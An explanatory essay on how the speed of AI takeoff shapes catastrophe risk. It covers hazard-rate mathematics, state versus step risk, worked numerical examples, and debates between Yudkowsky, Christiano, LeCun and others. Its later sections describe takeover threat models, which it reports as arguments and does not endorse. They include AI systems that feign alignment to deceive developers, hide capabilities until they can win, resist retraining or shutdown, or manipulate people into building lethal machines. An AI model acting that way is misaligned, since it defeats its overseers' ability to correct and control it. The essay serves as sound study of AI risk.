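# How the speed of AI takeoff shapes the timing of catastrophe risk

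## What takeoff speed and hazard mean

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond that of human experts. Nobody knows whether it would take days or decades. Some researchers think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. If they are right, the speed of takeoff may determine whether the danger passes quickly or lasts for years.

Writers use "takeoff speed" for several different quantities, and "risk" both for the danger in a given month and for the danger summed over a whole period. These distinctions matter for judging the common view that speed determines the timing of the danger, with a fast takeoff concentrating it in one short, decisive episode and a gradual one spreading it over years of smaller trials and slow losses.

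A fast takeoff, in the sense that matters most for catastrophe, lasts days to several months, which is too short for society to respond while it is under way. For example, a regulator that needs a year to write a rule would finish after the takeoff was over. A gradual takeoff lasts years or more. Much of the literature calls this a "slow takeoff", which misleads newcomers because it can still transform the world within a decade.

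### Three ways to time a takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long the passage from human-level intelligence to superintelligence would take. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, lists his classes as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years), and slow (decades or centuries). Most of what people now call slow takeoff is moderate on this scale. AI Impacts also points out that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous, which makes its start and end hard to date.

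Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defines takeoff speed by the growth of the world economy, which avoids having to define "human-level" AI. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 percent a year, whereas at 3 percent, roughly the recent rate, doubling takes about 23 years. Even a slow takeoff would therefore bring much faster world growth than anyone has lived through. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, reports Christiano's comparison with an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. The definition's drawback for studying catastrophe is that AI could become dangerous before it makes up much of the economy.

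Forecasters at the AI Futures Project use milestones of ability instead. They measure takeoff from the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of an AI company's software engineering. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) restates this milestone as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. A later milestone is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The test in the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is whether the system could fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

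The time between those two milestones is a measure of takeoff, but a figure from the project should be given with its end point, because the group's own headline odds cover the time to superintelligence, a later milestone than top-expert-dominating AI. The group places superintelligence twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional. The project's takeoff can also start earlier than Bostrom's, because an Automated Coder might be mediocre at everything except code. The group calls its translation from AI research ability to general ability "very rough".

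A forecast can be gradual on one of these measures and fast on another. The essay *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that a takeoff can be slow in technological progress and still fast in world output. A reader who disputed the essay's curve replied with an example in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, AI output triples every year, and human output stays constant at 1 unit. World output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 1 unit to 3, which raises the total from 2 units to 4. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was 1/81 of a unit and the total was about 1.01. The total grew by a factor of 1.98 over those four years, just short of doubling, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test.

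If the Automated Coder arrives at the start of those four years and top-expert-dominating AI at the end, the AI Futures measure gives four years and Bostrom's measure also gives a period of years, so both make the takeoff gradual. Christiano's verdict is also sensitive to the assumption about human output. If human output grows by 1 percent a year instead of standing still, the four years contain a doubling, and the same AI progress counts as a slow takeoff instead of a fast one.

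### Timelines, smoothness and economic spread

A timeline is how long until takeoff begins, and takeoff speed concerns what happens after that. The two are easy to confuse in practice because the same models and people often forecast both. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, keeps them separate. Its model does not distinguish engineering skill from "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, so METR's researcher treats it as a forecast of the time to an Automated Coder or a superhuman AI researcher, not of what happens afterwards.

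Timelines can shorten without takeoff getting faster, as a revision by the AI Futures Project shows. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. According to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the group's medians for top-expert-dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. Because the start and end of takeoff moved together, its implied length stayed about the same.

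The two may still go together in fact, and forecasters disagree about how. In runs of the AI Futures Model, short timelines tend to come with fast takeoffs, because some of the same parameters drive both. Kokotajlo is not sure that this is right. If timelines turn out long, he suspects, so much computing power will have piled up by then that the takeoff could be extremely fast. People also hold preferences over the combinations: *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is an essay whose title makes sense only if a takeoff can start soon and still run slowly. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual loose name for AI that can do almost everything people can.)

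Continuity is about whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what the past trend would predict. Its size is the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same gain. If one new system improves a measure by as much as the previous ten years did, that is roughly a ten-year discontinuity. AI Impacts finds no convincing argument that AI is more likely to produce a large jump than technologies in general, for which the base rate is very low, though it treats the question as open.

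Someone could accept all of that and still expect a fast takeoff. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses the phrase "continuous, but fast" for curves such as world output over the last 10,000 years, which fit a single accelerating trend even though the Industrial Revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point with the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous, with each point only a little higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but is still too steep to ski down safely. The post reviews a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

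A takeoff might also last a decade and still include a few sudden leaps that no one foresaw. Smooth progress makes forecasting easier, and CeSIA argues that it also gives more reason to trust that a safety measure that works on weaker systems will work on stronger ones. But smoothness doesn't provide more time to test those measures.

The spread of AI through the economy is a separate matter. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish capabilities takeoff speed, or how quickly AI improves around human level, from impact takeoff speed, or how quickly its effect on the world grows. Christiano's test measures impact, while the AI Futures milestones measure capability. People who confuse the two can argue even when both sides are right. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*,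 a report for the research organisation RAND, attribute much, but not all, of the apparent disagreement among forecasters to such differences in what they are forecasting. In the expert survey they cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues note that question wording alone can move answers by ten to fifteen years, which would explain only part of the 69-year gap.

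*AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, goes further. It argues that no capability threshold has special significance, that AGI would have no immediate impact, and that even a long-term transformation of the economy is uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suspects that much of the current disagreement about AI risk comes from different views of how quickly AGI would change the world. She thinks people who are relaxed about extinction risk often expect AGI soon but expect the world to change much later, if at all.

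Cotra's own measure of takeoff speed is progress in physical technology. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI took over all their scientists' intellectual work. On the classic fast view, AI first improves itself to vastly superhuman ability within months, then takes months or even days to produce inventions that would have taken humans centuries. On the view that Cotra labels slow, the loop in which AI improves AI also requires automating the physical work behind it, so the change takes years. Skeptics expect a modest acceleration or none. Her measure is more relevant to catastrophe than output statistics are, because what an out-of-control system could do to people depends partly on the technology it could build. But an AI's abilities can be dangerous before they have any visible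 effect. A system used only inside the company that developed it adds almost nothing to world output and might still be able to escape control.

### Hazard rate and cumulative hazard

In the argument about takeoff, catastrophe means human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. A cyberattack that closed hospitals for a month would be terrible, but it would not count because people could recover and learn from it. Since a catastrophe can happen at most once, it is natural to model it with the mathematics that actuaries use for deaths and engineers use for the failure of parts.

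The hazard rate is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard rate added up over a period. At 1 percent a month for a year, H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12.

H is not yet a probability. To get one, cut the period into many short slices. If the hazard rate is h, the chance of getting through a slice of length Δt is about 1 − hΔt, which for a short slice is almost exactly e^(−hΔt). Getting through the whole period means getting through every slice, so the chances multiply and the exponents add up to −H. The chance of survival is therefore e^(−H), and the probability of catastrophe is

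P = 1 − e^(−H)

For H = 0.12 this gives about 11.3 percent. The result is slightly below 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen in November only if none happened from January to October. The difference is small over one year. Over ten years at the same 1 percent a month, H is 1.2 and the probability is about 70 percent, whereas adding the monthly figures would give 120 percent, which is impossible.

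All these figures are illustrations. Nobody has measured the hazard rate of advanced AI, and nobody can estimate it by counting past extinctions, so any number is a judgement. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to two possibilities: AI is safe and the hazard rate is zero, or AI is dangerous and the rate is 2 percent a month. Her hazard rate today is 1 percent a month, the same as before. But her probability of catastrophe within ten years is half of 1 − e^(−2.4), or about 45 percent, compared with about 70 percent if the rate stayed at 1 percent. Each month without a catastrophe is some evidence that AI is safe, so the rate she should assign falls over time. The formula still holds if H adds up the falling rate. Multiplying today's rate by a long period overstates the danger whenever part of that rate comes from uncertainty about how dangerous AI is.

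### The spike and the plateau

A hazard profile is the shape of the hazard rate over time. Two shapes dominate the argument about takeoff.

In the short spike, the rate stays near zero until AI systems are close to being able to take control, shoots up for days or months, and then drops almost to zero again. The drop is essential to this pattern, and it requires that by the end either the catastrophe has happened or something has removed the threat, for instance because the most powerful systems turned out to be trustworthy and now keep the others in check. In CeSIA's account of fast takeoff, which fits this pattern, there might be only one chance to get things right, with no time to fix problems after they emerge.

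In the long plateau, the rate rises to a modest level and stays there for years. Developers release and replace many systems, some fail in ways that people survive, and developers fix the problems they find. CeSIA's example is that when someone finds a jailbreak, a trick that gets a language model to ignore its safety rules, developers today can patch it in the next version. A plateau can also include a slower kind of loss, in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI until they cannot take them back.

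A short spike in hazard and a long plateau can carry the same total risk. A spike of 12 percent a month for one month and a plateau of 0.1 percent a month for ten years both have a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which gives a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent.

A fast takeoff could cause a spike in hazard followed by a plateau lasting years, if it ends with superhuman systems that nobody fully trusts and nobody can switch off. A gradual takeoff might have low hazard for a decade and then a sharp peak when some system first becomes able to take irreversible control. The pattern depends partly on whether danger builds up with each month that people spend at a given level of AI capability (state hazard) or arrives with each advance to a new level (step hazard).

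## How speed changes total risk

The distinction between state hazard and step hazard comes from chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom calls them "state risk" and "step risk". A state risk builds up as long as a condition lasts. A step risk comes only from the transition to a new condition, and a longer transition does not generally carry more risk.

An asteroid strike is a state risk. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that an asteroid of a certain size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, unless people find a way to deflect it. Every extra year of exposure adds some danger, which is a reason to end the exposure soon.

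The first launch of a new type of rocket is a step risk because the danger starts when the engines fire. Moving the launch from March to June does not add three months of danger, and halving the countdown does not halve the chance of an explosion. Rushing might raise that chance if the engineers skip checks, and a delay helps only if they use it to find faults.

The EA Forum describes AI as perhaps the clearest step risk, and associates step risks with human-made dangers and state risks with natural ones. The match is loose, since nuclear weapons are human-made but pose a state risk, being dangerous in every year that they exist.

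An AI takeoff probably contains both state hazard and step hazard. The state hazard is the risk that an AI system escapes control, which builds up with each month that companies and armies run systems nobody fully trusts. The step hazard is the chance, each time a developer switches on a more capable system, that the new system can take over and tries to.

Bostrom judged the state risk of living in a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it. According to *Superintelligence 27*, the notes of a reading group on his book, this was a big reason he considered fast progress in computer hardware undesirable, since better hardware brings advanced AI sooner. In the notes, Kenzi Amodei replies with an argument based on the "Great Filter". Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars and have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so something must stop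 nearly all planets from producing one. If that obstacle lies in our future, it probably isn't an AI that takes over and expands into space, because such an AI would be as visible as a spreading civilisation. Other dangers might then be worse than Bostrom thought, which would make waiting riskier. One participant answered that an AI could destroy a civilisation without ever leaving its planet, and another that the known dangers don't look deadly enough to account for much of the filter.

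That dispute is mostly about when takeoff should begin. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and tends to raise it otherwise. The effect of takeoff speed depends instead on how the state hazard compares with the step hazard during takeoff.

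### Adding up hazard by level instead of by month

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) derives how speed affects the total risk from a state hazard. The paper models the overall level of technology, A, over decades and centuries, but the derivation also applies to an AI takeoff if A stands for AI capability. It assumes that A keeps rising, so the world passes through each level exactly once, and that the hazard rate, h(A), depends only on the current level.

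Over the whole takeoff, the cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ h(A) dt

The same sum can run over levels of capability instead of months. Let v be the speed of progress, in units of capability per month. Crossing a thin slice of capability of thickness dA takes dA/v months, just as driving 10 kilometres at 50 kilometres an hour takes 10/50 of an hour. So dt = dA/v, and substituting this gives

H = ∫ h(A)/v dA

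The total, H, is now the sum over all levels of the hazard rate at each level divided by the speed of passing through it. Speed appears only in the denominator, so passing through any level faster lowers H. For example, if the hazard rate at a level is 2 percent a month, six months there adds 0.12 to H, and three months adds 0.06.

Here, acceleration lowers total risk because the world spends less time at each level it passes through. The hazard profile becomes narrower but no taller, so the area under it shrinks. This can look wrong to people living through the acceleration because, if higher levels are more dangerous, reaching them sooner raises the chance of catastrophe this month.

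The same reasoning makes going backwards unattractive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again.

Speed matters more when the state hazard is higher. In one simulation, the hazard rate today is 0.1 percent a year and the chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. A sudden jump that puts technology ten years ahead raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. If the hazard during an AI takeoff were 2 percent a month, skipping ten years of it would matter far more.

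### Hazard from the step itself

Suppose instead that the danger comes from developing new technology, and that a world that stopped developing it would be safe. In slides for a January 2025 conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) gave two examples, a virology laboratory at the frontier of its field and the building of an AI "with unknown but immediate impact". To model this they let the hazard rate rise with the speed of progress:

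step hazard rate = c(A) × v^ζ

Here c(A) is how dangerous the advances at level A are, and the exponent ζ (the Greek letter zeta) is how strongly the danger responds to speed. Dividing by v, as before, gives the total:

H = ∫ c(A) × v^(ζ−1) dA

Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard in each month by 2^ζ and halves the number of months, so the total changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1).

If ζ = 1, the factor is 1 and speed does not affect total risk. Each advance carries a fixed chance of disaster, whether advances come once a year or once a week. The common picture of takeoff is exactly right in this case, because speed changes only the timing of the danger. The economist Chad Jones has built models of this type, including one of AI risk and an earlier one that he compared to Russian roulette, where pulling the trigger faster does not change the odds for each pull.

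If ζ is above 1, running two experiments at the same time is riskier than running them in sequence. ζ could easily be above 1 for AI. A company that finishes studying one system before it trains the next can avoid repeating its flaws, but if it trains both at once, it may build the same flaw into both. With ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the total step hazard.

If ζ is below 1, simultaneous experiments are safer than sequential ones, so speed lowers total risk. ζ might be below 1 if most of the danger came from a few weeks of disruption and several new systems could arrive during the same weeks. This seems the least likely case for AI, although nobody has measured ζ for AI or for any other technology that could cause a catastrophe.

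With ζ = 1, halving the speed of progress doesn't change total risk, because the world still eventually carries out every dangerous experiment. But a permanent halt before the most dangerous experiments would avoid them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that complete stagnation is the safest path when the hazard comes only from progress itself.

Uncertainty about dates can hide the difference between a spike and a plateau. A step hazard appears as a sudden drop on a graph of the chance that humanity is still alive. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* notes that a random date makes this drop more gradual but doesn't change its size. So a forecaster who is sure the danger will come in a single month of the next ten years, but has no idea which, will assign a low, steady hazard rate to the whole decade, which looks like a plateau even though she expects a spike.

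### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A takeoff covers a fixed range of capability at a steady pace and lasts T months. The state hazard is 0.02 a month at every level. The step hazard adds up to 0.2 if the takeoff lasts 18 months. A takeoff of T months runs at 18/T times that pace, so

H = 0.02 × T + 0.2 × (18/T)^(ζ−1)

The probability of catastrophe during the takeoff is 1 − e^(−H), as before.

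| ζ | Length of takeoff | State hazard | Step hazard | H | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 0.12 | 0.115 | 0.235 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 18 months | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 60 months | 1.20 | 0.365 | 1.565 | 79% |
| 1 | 6 months | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 27% |
| 1 | 18 months | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 43% |
| 1 | 60 months | 1.20 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 75% |
| 2 | 6 months | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 51% |
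| 2 | 18 months | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 43% |
| 2 | 60 months | 1.20 | 0.06 | 1.26 | 72% |

If ζ is 1 or less, the fastest takeoff is the safest. If ζ is 2, a six-month takeoff is more dangerous than an 18-month one because it is three times as fast and has three times the step hazard. A five-year takeoff has almost no step hazard, but its 60 months of state hazard make it the most dangerous of the three.

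When ζ = 2, a takeoff of intermediate length is safest. H is then 0.02T + 3.6/T. Its slope, 0.02 − 3.6/T², is zero when T² = 180, so risk is lowest for a takeoff of a little over 13 months. The state hazard and the step hazard are then each about 0.27, and the probability of catastrophe is about 42 percent. Risk changes little near this minimum. Takeoffs of 10 months and 18 months both have an H of 0.56, and their probability of catastrophe is only about one and a half percentage points higher.

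This answer depends heavily on the state hazard. If the hazard is 0.002 a month instead of 0.02, the safest takeoff with ζ = 2 lasts about 42 months and carries a risk of about 16 percent, while a six-month takeoff carries about 46 percent. So two people could agree about how dangerous rushed experiments are but disagree about whether a takeoff should last one year or three and a half, because one thinks each month of waiting is ten times as dangerous as the other does.

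Because H adds up level by level, each level of capability has its own best speed. With ζ = 2, that speed rises with the square root of the state hazard, so if one level has four times the state hazard of another and the same step danger, its best speed is twice as high. The best plan might be to go quickly through some levels and slowly through others.

### The safest speed is above zero

Trammell and Aschenbrenner have changed how they state their main result. In the 2024 version, they concluded that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly enough or if speed itself contributes to the danger. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, they write instead about a risk-minimising growth rate, which "is typically positive and may easily be high" (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025). Below that rate, they say, faster growth improves both consumption and safety.

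A passage from the newer version, which 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, explains why there is a best speed. If the hazard rate is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation (ζ > 1 in the model above), faster growth raises the hazard from experiments while it lowers the state hazard, and the two effects can balance at a finite speed. That speed remains positive as long as there is any state hazard. In the invented example, too, a smaller state hazard makes the best takeoff longer, but only a state hazard of zero makes it endless.

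A positive best speed means that stopping forever is not the safest choice, but the current speed could still be above the best one. In the example with ζ = 2, a world heading for a six-month takeoff would lower its risk from 51 to 42 percent by slowing to 13 months, even though it faces a substantial state hazard the whole time. 2PM, a business publication, therefore overstates the result when it takes the paper as a case against slowing down and writes that slower progress becomes safer only "under extremely narrow conditions". The theorem doesn't show whether AI developers are moving faster or slower than the safest speed, which is an empirical question.

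### If the hazard never falls

The worked example counts risk only until takeoff ends. This is a fair way to compare speeds if the later danger depends only on later capability levels and how quickly AI moves through them, because that danger is then the same after a fast takeoff as after a gradual one. But the example doesn't address whether the later danger is survivable.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that long-run survival is possible only if the cumulative hazard H stays finite over all time, which requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero. If the rate stays at 2 percent a month after takeoff, the chance of surviving ten years is about 9 percent and the chance of surviving twenty is below 1 percent. If the rate stays above some fixed floor greater than zero at every level of capability, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed of takeoff.

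The hazard must also fall quickly enough to keep its total finite. Suppose it is 1/(1+t) a year after t years, which is 1 percent a year by year 99. Its total over all time is infinite, so catastrophe is still certain. If the hazard is 1/(1+t)² instead, the total is 1, and the chance of survival is about 37 percent.

Between these cases, a permanent acceleration can make survival possible. Suppose the hazard rate is 1/(1+A) a year, where A is the level of technology, so more advanced technology is safer. If A rises by one unit a year, the hazard rate is the slowly falling one above, and catastrophe is certain. If A grows as the square of time, the total hazard over all time is about 1.57 and the chance of survival is about 21 percent.

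People who think the hazard will never fall have a reason to prefer slower progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy when catastrophe is inevitable. At a constant hazard rate, the expected wait for catastrophe is one divided by the rate. A world that stays at a level of technology with a hazard of 0.1 percent a month can expect to last 1,000 months, or about 83 years. If it advances to a level where the hazard is 2 percent a month and stays there, it can expect to last about four years. On this view, slowing down delays the expected catastrophe by decades but does not prevent it.

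After a fast takeoff, the hazard could fall because trustworthy AI systems remove the threat. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason that doesn't depend on such systems. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption is worth less to them and staying alive is worth more, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. In their model, a planner following the best policy accepts the risks of new technology at first and later spends heavily on reducing them. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern in which pollution grows as a country industrialises and shrinks once its people can afford to clean up. In their simulation, which runs from 1949 with parameters partly chosen for illustration, the hazard begins to fall around 2049.

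This works only if extra consumption loses value fast enough as people get richer. If it loses value more slowly, the planner never spends enough on safety, and catastrophe remains certain under the policy she considers best. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the evidence favours the faster loss.

When the danger comes from progress itself, the planner also responds to faster progress with stricter safety measures. A brief acceleration can therefore lower total risk even if ζ is somewhat above 1, provided that she has already begun to give up consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this effect because it assumes that one safety measure can protect against any number of simultaneous experiments. That is reasonable for monitoring wastewater to detect a new disease, which helps however many laboratories are operating, but not for safety equipment,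 which each laboratory needs separately.

Another problem with applying the model to AI is that its planner adjusts policy immediately and optimally, which real governments do not do. In a fast takeoff, governments might not respond in time, and the wealth that is supposed to pay for safety might arrive after the most dangerous months.

### Safety measures that run on calendar time

The basic result assumes that an acceleration is balanced, so that it speeds up everything that affects the hazard, including vaccines as well as pathogens, and monitoring as well as the systems being monitored. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which this is false. Let the hazard rate be A × x, where A is technology and x is the share of its danger that safety measures fail to remove. Suppose that x = 1/(1+t)², so that safety improves over time at a rate that technological progress doesn't affect.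 If technology grows as (1+t)^k, the hazard rate is (1+t)^(k−2).

When k is below 1, the total hazard is finite and equals 1/(1−k). For k = 0.5 it is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If technology speeds up so that k = 1.5, the hazard rate still falls every year, but only as 1/√(1+t). That is too slow for the total to stay finite, so the chance of survival drops to zero. Slower technology is always safer in this example because the danger grows with A and the protection does not depend on it.

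Some of the protection against AI probably would not speed up with AI. Treaties take years to negotiate, and courts and regulators learn from cases that take time to arise. Other protection would speed up. If AI systems can do reliable safety research, a faster takeoff also makes that research faster, and the balanced model is closer to the truth.

The invented takeoff shows how much this matters. Suppose ζ stays at 1, so that speed alone does not change the step hazard, and better protection halves both hazards every 12 months, whatever the pace of AI. (Some models get a similar effect by treating safety knowledge as a stock that grows with time.) At the start of takeoff, the hazard rate is the state hazard plus 0.2/T a month. The total hazard over T months is that starting rate multiplied by 17.3 × (1 − 2^(−T/12)), which is about 5.1 for a six-month takeoff, 11.2 for an 18-month one and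 16.8 for a five-year one.

| State hazard at the start | Protection | 6 months | 18 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 a month | does not improve | 27% | 43% | 75% |
| 0.02 a month | halves the hazard every year | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| 0.002 a month | does not improve | 19% | 21% | 27% |
| 0.002 a month | halves the hazard every year | 16% | 14% | 9% |

If the state hazard is higher, improving protection removes most of the disadvantage of a gradual takeoff, but the fast takeoff is still the safest. If the state hazard is lower and protection doesn't improve, the fast takeoff is also the safest, but by a smaller margin. If the state hazard is lower and protection improves, the order reverses, and the five-year takeoff has slightly more than half the risk of the six-month one.

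The length of a takeoff therefore does not determine its total risk. In these examples, total risk ranges from 9 to 79 percent for a five-year takeoff and from 16 to 51 percent for a six-month one. Which is safer depends on the size of the state hazard, how the step hazard responds to speed, and whether protection improves with calendar time or with AI progress.

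## Why a fast takeoff gathers the danger into one episode

The argument that a fast takeoff causes a short spike in hazard has four steps. First, AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI. Second, one project pulls far ahead of the others. Third, rivals and governments cannot react in time. Fourth, the spike ends in safety or catastrophe depending on whether the leading system is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what the people responsible for it intend.

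### AI research that speeds itself up

In the mid-1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". This process is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Bostrom took up the idea in *Superintelligence*. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that past a critical point self-improvement would reach superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less" (quoted in Luuk, 2026, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*).

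Whether AI progress explodes depends on the factor s by which each generation speeds up research and the factor d by which the work needed for each further improvement grows. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first generation takes 12 months to produce its successor. The next step then takes 12 × d/s months, the one after that 12 × (d/s)², and so on.

If each step doubles research speed and the amount of work per step stays the same, the steps take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and the total never exceeds 24 months. If the work also doubles with each step, every step takes 12 months and there is no explosion. If the work triples, each step takes 1.5 times as long as the one before.

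Some parts of AI research take just as long however fast the researcher thinks. Companies have to train and test each new system on a limited stock of chips. If that takes at least a month per generation, ten generations take at least ten months. Luuk counts limits on computing power and diminishing returns among the standard objections to an intelligence explosion. Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research, and that AI companies are best placed to measure it.

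### How a lead becomes decisive

A lead of a few months matters more when progress is fast. Suppose one project is six months ahead of a rival on the same path. If AI ability, measured by, say, how much research it can do, doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. If the whole takeoff lasts three months, the leader's takeoff ends before the rival's begins.

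Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. The holder could be a company, a government or an AI system acting on its own. The blog post *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* describes an economic and a military route to dominance. If AI can do most labour, economic power depends heavily on how much AI an actor can run. Military dominance might come from drone swarms or from cyber weapons powerful enough to decide a war.

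Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, rejects this step. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break the arguments in a series of podcast interviews into premises. LeCun's premises include that breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and that people's own AI assistants will block AI systems that try to manipulate them. The paper compares his argument with that of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current AI can do, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

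LeCun's argument is much stronger for a gradual takeoff than for a fast one. If breakthroughs take three months to spread, rivals stay close behind during a ten-year takeoff, but a six-week takeoff might end before the breakthroughs reach them.

### The first critical try

A decisive lead would be less alarming if developers could be confident that the leading system was aligned. Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives the best-known argument that they could not be.

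Developers usually make a technology safe by trying it, watching how it fails and fixing the fault. This works for AI as long as the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe. At some point they will run the first system that could take irreversible control if it were misaligned, which Yudkowsky calls the first critical try. If that try fails, nobody is left to learn from it, so safety methods that worked on weaker systems have to work on this one the first time.

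He gives two main reasons to expect the methods not to carry over. First, developers train an AI by letting it act, judging the result and adjusting the system, and they cannot do this with actions that would kill the people judging. They must therefore train it in safe conditions and hope its good behaviour lasts in dangerous ones. Second, some faults may not appear in safe conditions at all.

Yudkowsky gives the example of a system that pretends to be aligned in order to deceive its developers. Without knowing anything else about this problem, one might guess that it appears about halfway through the sequence of alignment problems. About half of the problems would then first appear after AI systems had begun to deceive the people looking for these problems.

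In a 2022 essay on what he called the "sharp left turn", Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares argued that an AI's abilities may at some point abruptly begin to generalise widely, so that a system trained on some tasks becomes good at many others at once. He pointed to human brains, which evolved to suit life in small groups but also turned out to be capable of physics and spaceflight. Soares did not expect alignment to generalise in the same way, because a system with false beliefs about the world will run into evidence against them in every field, while nothing comparable corrects its goals.

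Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers can learn from their mistakes until an AI is capable of killing everyone, but not afterward, and that the central difficulty is getting from the first period to the second.

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) illustrates the problem with the example of Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars. Engineers could update its software from Earth, so a fault discovered after launch did not have to end the mission. In November 1982, an update meant to improve how the battery discharged accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. A developer who plans to retrain or switch off a faulty AI could lose control in the same way if the fault makes the AI resist.

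Joe Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), explains that having a critical try does not make failure likely. The first sip from a bottle of water is a critical try, because someone who drinks deadly poison can't learn from the mistake, but the water is almost certainly fine, so the sip isn't worrying. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as they did with the Moon landing, by practising in similar but less dangerous conditions. The argument therefore also needs the premise that developers can't learn enough from weaker systems.

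Yudkowsky's 2026 essay defends that premise by analogy with another probe, Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993. The engineers knew a lot from earlier missions and from physics, but no test on Earth fully reproduced an 11-month flight in zero gravity. The investigators' best guess was that leaking fuel vapour built up in the pipes during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Yudkowsky argues that people can learn a great deal before a critical try and still not learn enough. The analogy shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is with AI.

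### Christiano's weaker predecessors

Christiano accepts much of this argument. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, that an AI takeover could be abrupt, and that people would have very little chance of keeping control if extremely powerful misaligned systems were running on a server farm. He thinks the transition from AI having a large impact to an unrecognisably transformed world will more likely take years than decades, and might take months. His main disagreement is about what the world will look like at the first critical try.

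In Yudkowsky's illustration, an AI uses the internet to get unsuspecting people to help it build microscopic machines that kill everyone. Christiano replies that slightly weaker systems would come first, and would already have transformed research or killed people in more boring ways. The system in Yudkowsky's story would therefore not appear in today's world, where nobody has an AI that could help detect or stop it.

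Weaker systems could change the world in this way only if they used their abilities openly, and Yudkowsky often imagines systems that hide what they can do until they can win. Christiano answers that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which weeds out systems that hold back. A system able to design such machines would have predecessors that visibly did something almost as impressive.

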